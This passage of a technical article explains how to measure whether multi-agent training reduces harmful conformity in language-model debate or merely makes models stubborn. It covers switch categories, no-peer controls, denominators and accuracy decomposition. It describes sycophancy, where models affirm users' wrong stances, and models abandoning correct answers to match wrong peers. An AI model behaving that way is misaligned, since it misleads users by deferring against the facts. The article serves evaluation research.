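# Measuring Whether Multi-Agent Training Reduced Harmful Conformity or Made a Language Model Stubborn

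## Background: answer changes in groups of language models and what training can do to them

Multi-agent debate gets one answer from several language models. Each model (an "agent", or a "peer" to the others) first answers a question alone. It then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and answers again, and this exchange may repeat for several rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) formally defines a version in which an agent's input in each round consists of the question, its own last reply and its peers' last replies, and a majority vote over the final replies decides the group's answer. The agents can be copies of one model or different models.

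Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* and illustrated it with a word problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595 gems, which Agent 2 gives in the first round. Agent 1 sets up the algebra wrongly, tries a few values and settles on 225. In the second round, Agent 1 adopts Agent 2's count of 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. In the third round, it says that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees on 595.

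The debate worked, but Agent 1's last reply states agreement without any arithmetic. Agent 1 could have written much the same reply if Agent 2 had been wrong. One good outcome therefore cannot show whether an agent checked its peer's reasoning or simply went along with it.

Debate has also had mixed effects on accuracy. With three copies of a ChatGPT-era model and two rounds of debate, Du and colleagues raised accuracy from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school maths. A majority vote without debate reached 81.0% on the grade-school maths. They also noted that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Wynn and colleagues, working with three small models from 2023 and 2024, found that debate lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense questions in every group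 they tried. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the accuracy of three copies of Mistral-7B fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one.

### Conformity and sycophancy

From here on, conformity means changing an answer to match what peers say, whether or not the peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, use the word more narrowly, only for cases where a model that was right on its own adopts a peer's wrong answer. They tested 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) against scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly on their own, and on 71.0% of those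 in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options.

Sycophancy is a related failure that is easily confused with conformity. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that stance conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. The pressure comes from a user rather than from other models. A model can also be sycophantic in its first reply, by endorsing a user's mistake, whereas conformity requires it to change an earlier answer. The paper's sycophancy measure covers only prompts in which the user is wrong, so it gives no credit for accepting a correction, which is a large part of what a debate is supposed to produce.

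Wynn and colleagues tried to test whether a habit of agreeing with users carries over to peers by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. The instruction did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases such changes became more frequent. This is fairly weak evidence either way, because the agents were only told about a payoff, not given one, and a sycophantic model might well ignore the instruction. Still, the result suggests that asking for correctness is not enough, which is one reason to turn to training.

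### The four outcomes

When a question has a known right answer, there are four possible outcomes after an agent answers it, sees its peers' responses, and answers again. A correct answer can stay correct or become incorrect, which is a harmful switch. An incorrect answer can stay incorrect or become correct, which is a beneficial switch.

An agent that "stays incorrect" may repeat its wrong answer or replace it with another wrong one. Such a replacement is a lateral switch, as when Agent 1 moves from 225 to 560. Lateral switches do not change accuracy, so a table of right and wrong answers will miss them, but they show that the agent is changing its answers. They cannot occur on a question with only two options.

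An agent can also switch answers without conforming. Agent 1's 560 matched no other agent's answer, although it used half of Agent 2's working. An agent can also abandon a right answer for a wrong one that no peer proposed, which is a harmful switch but not conformity. Hussain and Nielbo count such third answers separately, along with refusals to answer. Together these make up between 2% and 9% of the cases in which a model that was initially right faced a wrong group.

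### Kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change how a model behaves in a group. Developers collect example replies and train the model to make those replies more probable. The examples might show an agent keeping a correct answer when the rest of the group is wrong. A model can fit such examples equally well by checking its peers' arguments or by always repeating its first answer.

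Preference optimisation starts from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to many such comparisons so that it can give replies a numerical score. They then train the language model to score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

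Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a batch of replies to one prompt, a scoring rule grades each reply, and training reinforces those that score above the batch average. The "group" is this batch of replies, not a group of agents. With a correctness reward, the rule compares each reply's final answer with the known correct answer, so a rater's preference for agreeable replies cannot directly affect the score.

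In self-play, the training data come from the model's own debates. Several copies of the model debate, and the transcripts supply examples for fine-tuning, pairs for DPO or prompts for GRPO. Du and colleagues suggested using debates to produce training data this way. Wynn and colleagues cite later work that trained separate generator and critic agents and got better results than untrained debate.

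Any of these methods can move the rate of switching without anybody intending it. Shapira and colleagues prove a result about RLHF that helps to explain why. Let r be the reward, let g be a score for some behaviour, and let β be the strength of the training. For small β, the change in the average of g on a given prompt is approximately

β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance runs over the replies that the untrained model would give. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this means that training makes it more common when the replies that show it earn a higher average reward than the replies that do not. Shapira and colleagues apply the result to agreement with false beliefs, but the theorem holds for any bounded g.

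Let g be "keeps its first answer" and r be correctness. Keeping the first answer earns the reward only on prompts where that answer was right, so training pushes the model towards keeping on those prompts and towards changing on the rest. The theorem treats an idealised model that can adjust its replies to each prompt separately, and such a model would learn to keep right answers and change wrong ones. A real model has to generalise, and it can learn this distinction only as far as it can tell the cases apart. Where it cannot, it would probably learn something like the average push, which favours keeping if most of the training prompts begin with a right answer. This last step is an extrapolation from the theorem that Shapira and colleagues did not test. If it holds, an unselective drop in switching would be an unsurprising result of training, even with a perfectly accurate reward.

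### Two models with the same total

Suppose that an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions, shows it its peers' answers, and asks them again. The model's first answers are right on 600 questions and wrong on 400. Two teams then train the model using different methods, and the evaluator repeats the test on both trained models. Assume for simplicity that neither method changes the first answers. The numbers are invented.

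| Outcome | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stays correct | 500 | 600 | 550 |
| Harmful switch | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Beneficial switch | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Lateral switch | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Same incorrect answer | 300 | 300 | 350 |
| Total switches | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct at the end | 580 | 680 | 590 |

Both teams can truthfully report that training halved the number of switches. Model A lost only harmful switches, which increased its selectivity, meaning that it adopts right peer answers much more readily than wrong ones. Model B developed stubbornness, a general reluctance to change answers, and lost half of its switches of every kind, including the corrections that made the discussion useful.

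Harmful switches fell by half in both models, so reporting only those would not distinguish them. Final accuracy can also mislead. Model B's rise from 580 right answers to 590 after training looks like modest progress, but a model that ignored its peers altogether would finish with 600. When harmful switches outnumber beneficial ones, as they did for Wynn and colleagues, almost any reduction in switching will raise accuracy somewhat. The two models differ in the row of beneficial switches, and an evaluator can fill in that row only by including questions that the model first gets wrong and its peers get right.

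### The human precedent

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. Solomon Asch first reported his conformity experiments in 1951. He wrote in *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments* (Asch, 1952) that he wanted to find out what leads people to resist or yield to group pressure that is contrary to fact. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a standard line. The rest of the group were confederates of the experimenter, who all named the same wrong line on the critical trials.

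*Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) reports that participants in Asch's 1956 study gave the group's wrong answer in 33.4% of their critical responses and chose the right line in 63.3%. The remaining 3.3% were compromises between the truth and the group's error, similar to Agent 1's 560. Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated the main finding with 210 people in *The power of social influence*. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers.

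On Asch's critical trials, however, the group was always wrong, so a participant who looked carefully at the lines would have scored the same as one who paid no attention to anyone. Hussain and Nielbo make this point about tests of language models. They credit the psychologist Richard Willis (1965) with the distinction that such tests miss, between independence (judging each claim on its merits) and anticonformity (refusing to change one's answer). Both lead to keeping a right answer when the group is wrong, so a test can tell them apart only when the group is right.

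An evaluator needs that contrast, but the labels do not fit Willis's definitions. *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations* (Willis and Hollander, 1963) defines pure independence as giving other people's expectations no weight in one's decisions, so that a person always stays with the first answer. Pure anticonformity means always doing the opposite of what the others do, which is a form of dependence because their behaviour fully determines the response. On these definitions, a model that never changes its answer is independent, and neither definition depends on whether the response is well judged. "Selectivity" and "stubbornness" are therefore safer terms for language models.

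Willis (1965) later added a further pure response, variability, which means changing one's answer at every opportunity, whatever the others do. Critics doubted that people would ever behave like that, but the possibility is a practical concern for language models. When Du and colleagues had a single agent critique its own answer, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU and rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic. Each figure has a margin of around five points, so neither shift is firm, but they are reason enough to measure how often a model changes its answers without peers before attributing the changes to peers.

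Willis and Hollander also faced the problem of testing only one kind of case. Their 36 participants judged whether lines were longer or shorter than a stated length, saw a partner's supposed judgement, and judged again. The partner agreed with the first judgement half of the time. If independence were scored only as the share of disagreements in which a participant kept the first answer, someone who always contradicted the partner would get a perfect score, because there were only two options. When the partner agrees, however, the contrarian abandons the first answer and an independent person keeps it. Willis and Hollander therefore multiplied this share by the share of first answers that the participant kept when the partner agreed, which is zero for a pure contrarian.

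## Running the test and counting switches by direction

To tell Model A from Model B, a test must include cases where each model is right and its peers are wrong, and cases where the reverse is true. Live debates may not produce enough of either. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of the same model. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 questions, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 141, and copies of Llama-3-8B on only 67. An evaluator could run out of disagreements, especially if training made the copies more consistent. Scripted peers avoid this problem because the evaluator decides when they disagree with the model.

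### The procedure

The evaluator runs the same steps on each checkpoint (a saved version of the model, here the one before or the one after the training):

1. Ask every question without peers and record the answer.
2. Sort the questions into those that the checkpoint answered correctly and those that it answered incorrectly.
3. Show the checkpoint its own first answer along with the peers' messages. If the first answer was right, the peers all give the same wrong answer. If it was wrong, they all give the right one.
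4. Ask the question again.
5. In a separate conversation, repeat the second request with the peers' messages removed. This is the no-peer control.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, used a similar design without the fifth step. Their models answered a question, read one-line messages ("I go with (B)") from six named peers, and answered again with the first answer still in the conversation.

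Sorting the questions by a single first answer is unreliable because that answer can be a lucky guess. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt three times for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22.4% of the pairs of replies disagreed. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a question as one the model can solve alone only if it was right in at least two of three runs. Their setup was simpler than a debate. One model passes its draft answer to a second model, which also has the documents or database description it needs to answer for itself. Their rule also applies to debates, but it requires three times as many first answers.

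### Frozen peer texts

Both checkpoints should receive the same peer messages, word for word. If the peers are live copies of the checkpoint, training changes them too, and the model may switch less only because its peers have become less persuasive. The evaluator therefore writes or generates the messages once and reuses them. Each question needs two sets of messages, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, because the new checkpoint may correctly answer a question that the old one gets wrong.

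The wrong answer must also be the same for both checkpoints. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, pushed each model towards the wrong option it already considered most probable. This is a demanding test of a single model, but two checkpoints can favour different wrong options, and their peers would then give different answers. Choosing a wrong option at random once and using it for both checkpoints avoids this problem.

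Seemingly minor changes to the prompt can change the results as much as a training method might. On GPQA-Diamond, Hao and colleagues found that the rate at which GPT-4o adopted peer answers fell from 29.2% to 25.6% when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The rate was 20.8% in groups of three and 32.6% in groups of eleven. Reordering the peers' answers changed it by less than two percentage points.

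The evaluator also has to decide whether the peers give reasons. Hao and colleagues took 500 cases where they expected GPT-4o to be easy to mislead and had one peer support a fixed wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave only the answer, in 78.2% when the peer added generic filler that didn't address the question, and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so the filler that made GPT-4o more compliant seems to have made DeepSeek less so. Results from a test with bare answers are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a debate with arguments, and the size of the error will depend on the model.

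If the peers do argue, the right and wrong arguments should be about equally well written. Otherwise a model could look selective just because the correct arguments were more polished. Gong and colleagues built matched pairs by reversing the conclusion of an existing message while keeping its citations and step-by-step format, so the two versions shared 60–73% of their tokens. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, corrupting a right conclusion lowered the accuracy of the model reading the message, and correcting a wrong one raised it. A reversed message may contain steps that no longer support its conclusion. This is arguably an advantage here, because a model that checks the reasoning can notice the mismatch.

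### Recording the second answer

For each question, the evaluator records whether the model's second reply repeats its first answer, switches to the peers' answer, gives a third answer, is a refusal, or is unreadable by the scoring program.

Harmful switches mostly copy the peer's answer. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of them and found that 77 adopted the peer's specific wrong answer. In other studies, however, switches to an answer that no peer had given are common. Hao and colleagues recorded 2,436 changes after GPT-4o saw its peers' answers, and 295 of them ended on such an answer. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, even when all six peers agreed on the right answer, about a fifth of the initially wrong answers changed to an option that nobody had proposed, which is called a lateral switch.

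Refusals need a separate column because a switch from refusing to answering correctly can look like a corrected mistake. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studied a panel of three agents that judges whether a claim follows from a given piece of evidence, and scored abstentions as errors. Rewriting one agent's instructions raised accuracy on 120 examples from 53.3% to 59.2%, a gain of seven examples. In all seven, the panel had previously abstained rather than given a wrong label.

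When their program could not read a reply, Qu and colleagues retried up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. If that failed, they dropped the question for that model from every condition, which keeps the comparison balanced within a model. Dropping questions is riskier when comparing checkpoints, because if training made the model ramble when peers contradict it, the dropped replies would be the ones the test is meant to measure. Researchers should therefore report the number of unreadable replies for each checkpoint and condition.

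### Rates and their denominators

Three rates summarise the results:

harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ questions first answered correctly and then shown wrong peers

resistance = correct answers kept ÷ questions first answered correctly and then shown wrong peers

receptivity = beneficial switches ÷ questions first answered incorrectly and then shown right peers

The rates of harmful switches and kept answers share a denominator, so they add up to 100% when every reply contains a readable answer. Refusals and unreadable replies account for any shortfall. Receptivity has a different denominator and can change independently of the other two.

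Qu and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on questions from seven multiple-choice datasets, and their results show how much a single rate can leave out. Resistance here is one minus the harmful switch rate they report.

| Model | Harmful switch rate | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 4.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 20.4% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 38.7% | 39.9% |
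| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 81.6% | 5.0% |

Gemma made by far the fewest harmful switches of the four models, but it also ignored a unanimous and correct group 95% of the time. Qwen almost always followed its peers, whether they were right or wrong. Training that changed Qwen's results to match Gemma's would produce a more extreme version of Model B.

Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o not to change its answer merely because other agents had chosen differently. They first tried the instruction on 294 cases where GPT-4o had started with the right answer and seemed likely to abandon it. Harmful switches fell from 52.7% to 39.1% of cases, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But the apparent success came from the choice of cases, because when every first answer is correct, anything that makes the model switch less will help. They then gave the same instruction in the 20% of all cases where a switch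 to a peer's answer seemed most likely, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1 and lateral ones by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0).

Qu and colleagues found a similar result with a prompt that asked models to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer. The prompt cut the harmful switch rate from 63.9% to 41.2% and receptivity from 52.7% to 33.4%, mainly because models returned to their first answers.

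### Changes that happen without peers

Some of these switches would have happened anyway. To find out how many, Hao and colleagues took the questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, on which their five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. After losing eight questions to missing records, they had 1,040 questions and 5,200 agent-question pairs. From the same first answer, each agent then received three separate requests. One showed the agent its own answer and asked it to reconsider. Another added the four peers' answers, and a third added the peers' reasoning as well. (The paper's first version gives different figures, which older citations may repeat.)

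Without peers, 1,923 of the 5,200 answers (36.98%) changed. When the agent saw its peers' answers, 2,436 (46.85%) changed. An evaluator who ran only the version with peers would attribute all 2,436 changes to the peers, although 1,342 of the same pairs also changed when the agent reconsidered alone.

That leaves 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when alone. Hao and colleagues count conformity only among these pairs, and only when the agent then switched to an answer that a peer had given. This happened in 960 pairs (29.3%). In another 487, the agent also kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer once it saw the reasoning.

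| Event | Cases | Harmful | Beneficial | Lateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Stable until then, adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents that reconsidered their answers alone fixed more errors than they introduced, so comparing accuracy before and after a debate means attributing improvements to peers who had no part in them. In about a third of the cases where agents adopted a peer's answer, they replaced one wrong answer with another. The peers' reasoning led slightly more agents away from the right answer than towards it.

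The 37% figure is high because Hao and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. On all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7% of answers, and a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8%. The rate varies even more between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model gave different answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Gong and colleagues found almost no such instability. In a matched comparison on database queries, GPT-4o-mini made 17 harmful switches with the peer's message and 2 without it.

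An evaluator therefore has to measure the control rate for each checkpoint, rather than reuse one from another study or from the untrained checkpoint. If training lowers the harmful switch rate with peers from 20% to 10%, and the rate without peers falls from 12% to 2%, the peers account for eight points both before and after training. The model now makes fewer harmful switches when somebody repeats a question, which may well be useful, but its response to peers has not changed.

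The control should match the peer condition in everything but the peers, including the closing instruction and ideally the length. When Hu and Qu asked six small models to double-check their answers, the models changed 10.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. With six neutral lines such as "Please review the question carefully" in place of that request, the figure was 19.7%. Another option is to keep the peers but have them say nothing useful. In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44.0% of its answers when all six peers said they were unsure, and 39.4% when three peers gave the right answer and three gave wrong ones. The total number of changes is therefore almost useless as a measure of peer influence on that model.

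There are two ways to use the control, and they can give different results. Subtracting the rate of change without peers from the rate with peers gives a peer effect of 9.9 points for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro (46.85 − 36.98). Filtering out the pairs that were unstable without peers, as Hao and colleagues do, leaves 960 adoptions among 5,200 pairs, or 18.5%. Subtraction gives a lower figure because seeing peers also keeps some agents from changing answers they would have changed alone. For Qwen3-Plus, this effect is strong enough to lower the rate of change from 74.1% without peers to 47.8% with them. Subtraction would then suggest a negative peer effect, although Qwen3-Plus also adopted peer answers in 169 of the pairs that were stable alone.

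The filter is imperfect because it relies on a single request. An agent that wavers between two answers may, by chance, keep its answer in the control but change it in front of peers. Because the peers are copies of the same model, the new answer will often match one of theirs. Some of the 960 cases are probably chance changes like this. To estimate how many, one could run the control twice and count the answers that stay the same the first time but change the second.

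*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that requires more sampling. It samples the model's answer many times alone and many times after the model sees other participants' answers, then compares the two distributions. It also separates answers the model sometimes gives alone from those it never gave in any solo trial. If an answer it never gave alone becomes common once peers propose it, chance is a poor explanation. For comparing two checkpoints, the simplest sound choice is probably to subtract the control separately for harmful and beneficial switches, and to report the filtered counts beside the result.

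None of these controls shows whether the model is responding to peers or just to text, because removing the peers also removes their answer. Hu and Qu therefore deleted the speakers but kept the answer, as six lines reading "The answer is X". This turned 66.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 57.4% when each line had a label such as "Person 1" and 79.4% when the speakers were a panel of expert professors. Ordinary peers added nothing to the effect of the bare assertion. These switches still count as conformity when peers are present, but a trained model that makes fewer of them may have learned to distrust assertions in general, including those in a document it should believe. A condition with no speakers would help reveal this.

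### Opportunity and peer support

Peers can correct an agent only if at least one of them has the right answer. The evaluator guarantees this when the peers are scripted, but has to check it in a live debate, and the result of that check can change the conclusion.

When agents disagree about a question, an agent with the right answer always has at least one wrong peer whose answer it could adopt, but an agent with a wrong answer may have no correct peer. Of the 3,277 pairs that were stable alone in the GPT-4o experiment, 1,466 began with a right answer and 1,811 with a wrong one. Hao and colleagues found that 891 of the 1,811 had no correct peer and only 205 had a majority of correct peers. Dividing the 349 beneficial switches by all 1,811 wrong answers gives 19.3%, about the same as the harmful rate of 20.1% (295 of 1,466). Dividing them by the 920 cases with at least one correct peer gives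 37.9%. GPT-4o therefore appears fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the denominator excludes cases with no correct peer.

Rates for whole groups need the same care. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports how often a group of three that starts with two wrong answers and one right one ends up unanimously right, and how often a group that starts with two right answers and one wrong one ends up unanimously wrong. The paper calculates each rate using only the questions that began with the relevant split, which it identifies separately in each condition.

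When a peer's message includes its reasoning, it can give the reader a chance to switch to the right answer even if the peer's final answer is wrong. Gong and colleagues found 22 questions on which a message from the model Kimi-K2.6 had helped its reader despite reaching a wrong conclusion. In 86% of them, the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. An evaluator who uses full arguments should search them for the right answer before recording that no peer had it.

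The number of peers who hold a right answer matters as well as its availability, because three peers exert very different pressure from one. Agents that start out right also tend to have more peers who agree with them. In the GPT-4o experiment, 52% of the initially correct agents shared their answer with three of their four peers, compared with 29% of the initially wrong agents that had a correct peer. The percentages below show how often agents adopted a wrong or a right peer answer, grouped by how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

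| Peers sharing the first answer | Harmful, answers only | Beneficial, answers only | Harmful, with reasoning | Beneficial, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

To compare the two directions fairly, Hao and colleagues averaged the rows with the same weights for both. After this standardisation, agents that saw only answers adopted wrong ones 24.4% of the time and right ones 33.1% of the time. The gap of 8.75 points has a 95% interval from 4.3 to 13.4, and was almost the same (8.3 points) when the agents also saw reasoning. So GPT-4o favoured right answers, but the gap was about half as large as in the unadjusted rates.

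They also varied the number of correct peers directly. They chose 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and stuck to when alone, and showed it four scripted peer answers. It ended with the right answer in 5.6% of cases when no peer had it, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The step from none to one is the most informative because the split among peers stayed at three to one. Three peers backed the same wrong answer in both conditions, while the fourth changed from a different wrong answer to the right one. Making the right answer available added 8.4 percentage points. Most of the remaining rise came from conditions in which the majority also shifted, where a model that only counted how many peers gave each answer would improve too.

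A model is thus most likely to accept a correction when all its peers give the correct answer. It is reasonable to start with this case, since a model that fails even here is certainly stubborn. A lone correct peer among wrong ones is a much harder test, so the two results should not be averaged together.

### Why studies disagree about which direction dominates

Qu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion from Hao and colleagues. Six peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised the harmful switch rate by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%, while six who agreed on the right answer raised the beneficial switch rate by only 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

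Much of that contrast comes from the baseline. Both increases are measured from a mixed group in which three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, so the right answer already has the most votes. Such a group helps the model keep correct answers and fix wrong ones, which leaves a lot of room for harm to increase and little for benefit.

Hu and Qu, two members of the same team, later tested six models, including those four, on the same pool of questions, using a plain request to double-check as a baseline. With no peers, 10.3% of right answers became wrong and 7.6% of wrong answers became right. With six labelled persons in agreement, the rates were 57.4% and 55.5%. The asymmetry disappears when the baseline is subtracted, leaving increases of 47 and 48 points. The baseline may not explain everything, because the experiments also differ in other ways,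 including how they chose the wrong answer. Even before subtracting a baseline, the gap between the two rates was 11 points in the original experiment (62.9% and 51.5%) and only 2 points in the later one.

The composition of the groups also matters. In the unanimous conditions used by Qu and colleagues, no peer ever shares the model's first answer. The nearest equivalent in the GPT-4o data is the top row of the last table, where the agent stands alone. The match is imperfect, since an agent that is alone with a wrong answer may have just one correct peer among four, whereas Qu and colleagues always supplied six. In that row, harmful switches exceed beneficial ones by eight points with bare answers and twenty points with reasoning. The first difference could easily be chance, given 98 and 178 cases, but the second probably is not. Hao and colleagues get their overall result from the more common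 situation in which at least one peer shares the agent's first answer.

In any study of this kind, the harmful and beneficial rates differ partly because they are measured on questions of different difficulty. The questions a model first gets right are mostly easier for it than those it gets wrong. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the peers in their study gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to create doubt but not enough to help a model solve a question it had failed.

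Raw counts also depend on how many answers were right to begin with. A model that starts at 90% accuracy has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. Wynn and colleagues counted more harmful than beneficial switches, whereas Hao and colleagues counted at least as many beneficial as harmful ones in all eight of their combinations of model and benchmark. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents disagreed, and on their main benchmark just 36.9% of the first answers to those questions were right. Beneficial switches made up 54.2% of the switches that changed correctness on that benchmark, the only one where their lead was statistically clear.

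To evaluate a training method, it is enough to measure how each switch rate changes between checkpoints, without settling which direction is generally more common. If the peers and questions stay the same, difficulty, baseline and group composition distort both checkpoints in a similar way. A published claim that "harmful switches dominate" is a weak reason to accept a method that suppresses switches in both directions.

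### From switches to accuracy

Even a favourable balance of switches may not improve the group's decision. On the questions where the GPT-4o agents disagreed, the average agent's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after it reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% after it read its peers' answers and reasoning. By that measure, the peers contributed 3.7 of the 9 points. But a majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 76.22% at the start and 77.35% both after the agents reconsidered alone and after the full exchange. Hao and colleagues traced the tie to 107 questions where the exchange made the vote right and another 107 where it made the vote wrong. The full exchange also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. A report of a successful debate should therefore include the score that the same agents reach without debating.

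When a panel changes a label, the new label is often wrong. Ji compared a single model's verdicts with the three-agent panel's and checked the labels that differed. On RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written text that may contain unsupported claims, 54.3% of the changed labels were correct. The share was 50.2% on a set that joined four claims into one and only 29.6% on WiCE, which tests claims from Wikipedia.

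The single model was GPT-5 mini and the panel was three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, so the comparison mixes the effect of debate with a change of model. It is also unclear what was counted, because RAGTruth contributes 3,792 changed labels, but its 500 examples in six speaking orders would yield only 3,000 panel verdicts. The share of changes that end correct also depends heavily on the starting accuracy. GPT-5 mini was right on 82.8% of WiCE, so labels flipped at random between the two options would have ended correct only about 17% of the time. The panel's changes ended correct 29.6% of the time, which is better than random, but they still introduced more errors than they fixed.

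## Correcting for gains in accuracy

Models A and B were easy to compare because neither training method changed their first answers. Real training usually changes them. A correctness reward gives the same credit for a right answer whether the model worked it out or took it from a peer, so the model often gets better at answering alone. It then starts with more right answers it could abandon and fewer wrong ones it could fix, so its switch counts change even if it treats its peers the same as before.

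### Accuracy after discussion

Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone, R its resistance and U its receptivity. After a discussion, its right answers are the ones it kept (a share R of p) and the ones it corrected (a share U of the remaining 1 − p). Its accuracy after discussion is therefore

A′ = pR + (1 − p)U.

Subtracting p from both sides gives the net effect of the discussion:

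A′ − p = (1 − p)U − p(1 − R),

which is the beneficial switches minus the harmful ones, each as a share of all questions.

In a scripted test, these are the R and U that the test reports. The equation also holds in a live debate, but only if R and U are the shares of answers kept and corrected across all cases, including those where no peer is wrong or no peer is correct. Those shares depend on the make-up of the group as well as the model.

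Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises a model's accuracy when it answers alone from 60% to 80% and its resistance from 80% to 85%, and leaves its receptivity at 30%. These rates produce the following results on 1,000 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 600 | 800 |
| Harmful switches | 120 | 120 |
| Beneficial switches | 120 | 60 |
| Right after discussion | 600 | 740 |
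| Relative change in accuracy | 0% | −7.5% |

The model keeps its right answers slightly more often than it did before training and accepts corrections just as readily. A reader who looked only at the counts would wrongly conclude that training had made it stubborn, since it corrects half as many mistakes and abandons just as many right answers. Looking only at the relative change would lead to the opposite error, that the model had become easier to mislead.

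Dividing the net effect by p shows where the −7.5% comes from:

A′/p − 1 = U × (1 − p)/p − (1 − R).

The ratio (1 − p)/p, the number of wrong answers for each right one, falls from 0.67 to 0.25 when accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, so the same receptivity offsets much less harm. To keep the relative change at zero with receptivity at 30%, the model would have needed 92.5% resistance. On a benchmark that scores robustness by relative change, a more accurate model therefore needs higher resistance to get the same score at the same receptivity.

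The identity can also divide the rise in final accuracy, from 60% to 74%, between better first answers and better responses to peers. With bars for the average of the before and after values, the change is

ΔA′ = Δp(R̄ − Ū) + p̄ΔR + (1 − p̄)ΔU.

The first term, from better first answers, is 10.5 points. The second, from higher resistance, is 3.5 points, and the third is zero. Reporting all 14 points as a gain in how the model handles discussion would overstate that gain fourfold.

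### When the mix of questions changes

Using rates instead of counts solves only part of the problem, because resistance is an average over questions. Suppose a model keeps its answer in the face of wrong peers on 95% of the easy questions it gets right, but on only 60% of the marginal ones, where it is less sure. Before training, it correctly answers 500 easy questions and 100 marginal ones, so it keeps 475 + 60 of 600 answers, or 89.2%. After training, it correctly answers the same 500 easy questions and 300 marginal ones, so it keeps 475 + 180 of 800, or 81.9%. Resistance has fallen by more than seven points, although the model keeps its answers at the same rate as before on each type of question.

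Receptivity can fall for the same reason. Suppose the model first got 400 questions wrong, and it accepts corrections 40% of the time on 200 marginal questions and 20% of the time on 200 hard ones. Its receptivity is 30%. Once it has learned the marginal questions, only the hard ones are left, and receptivity drops to 20%. The relative change in accuracy falls from +9.2% to −13.1%. An evaluator could easily report from these figures that training on debates had backfired, even though its only effect was to teach the model 200 answers.

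### Comparing like with like

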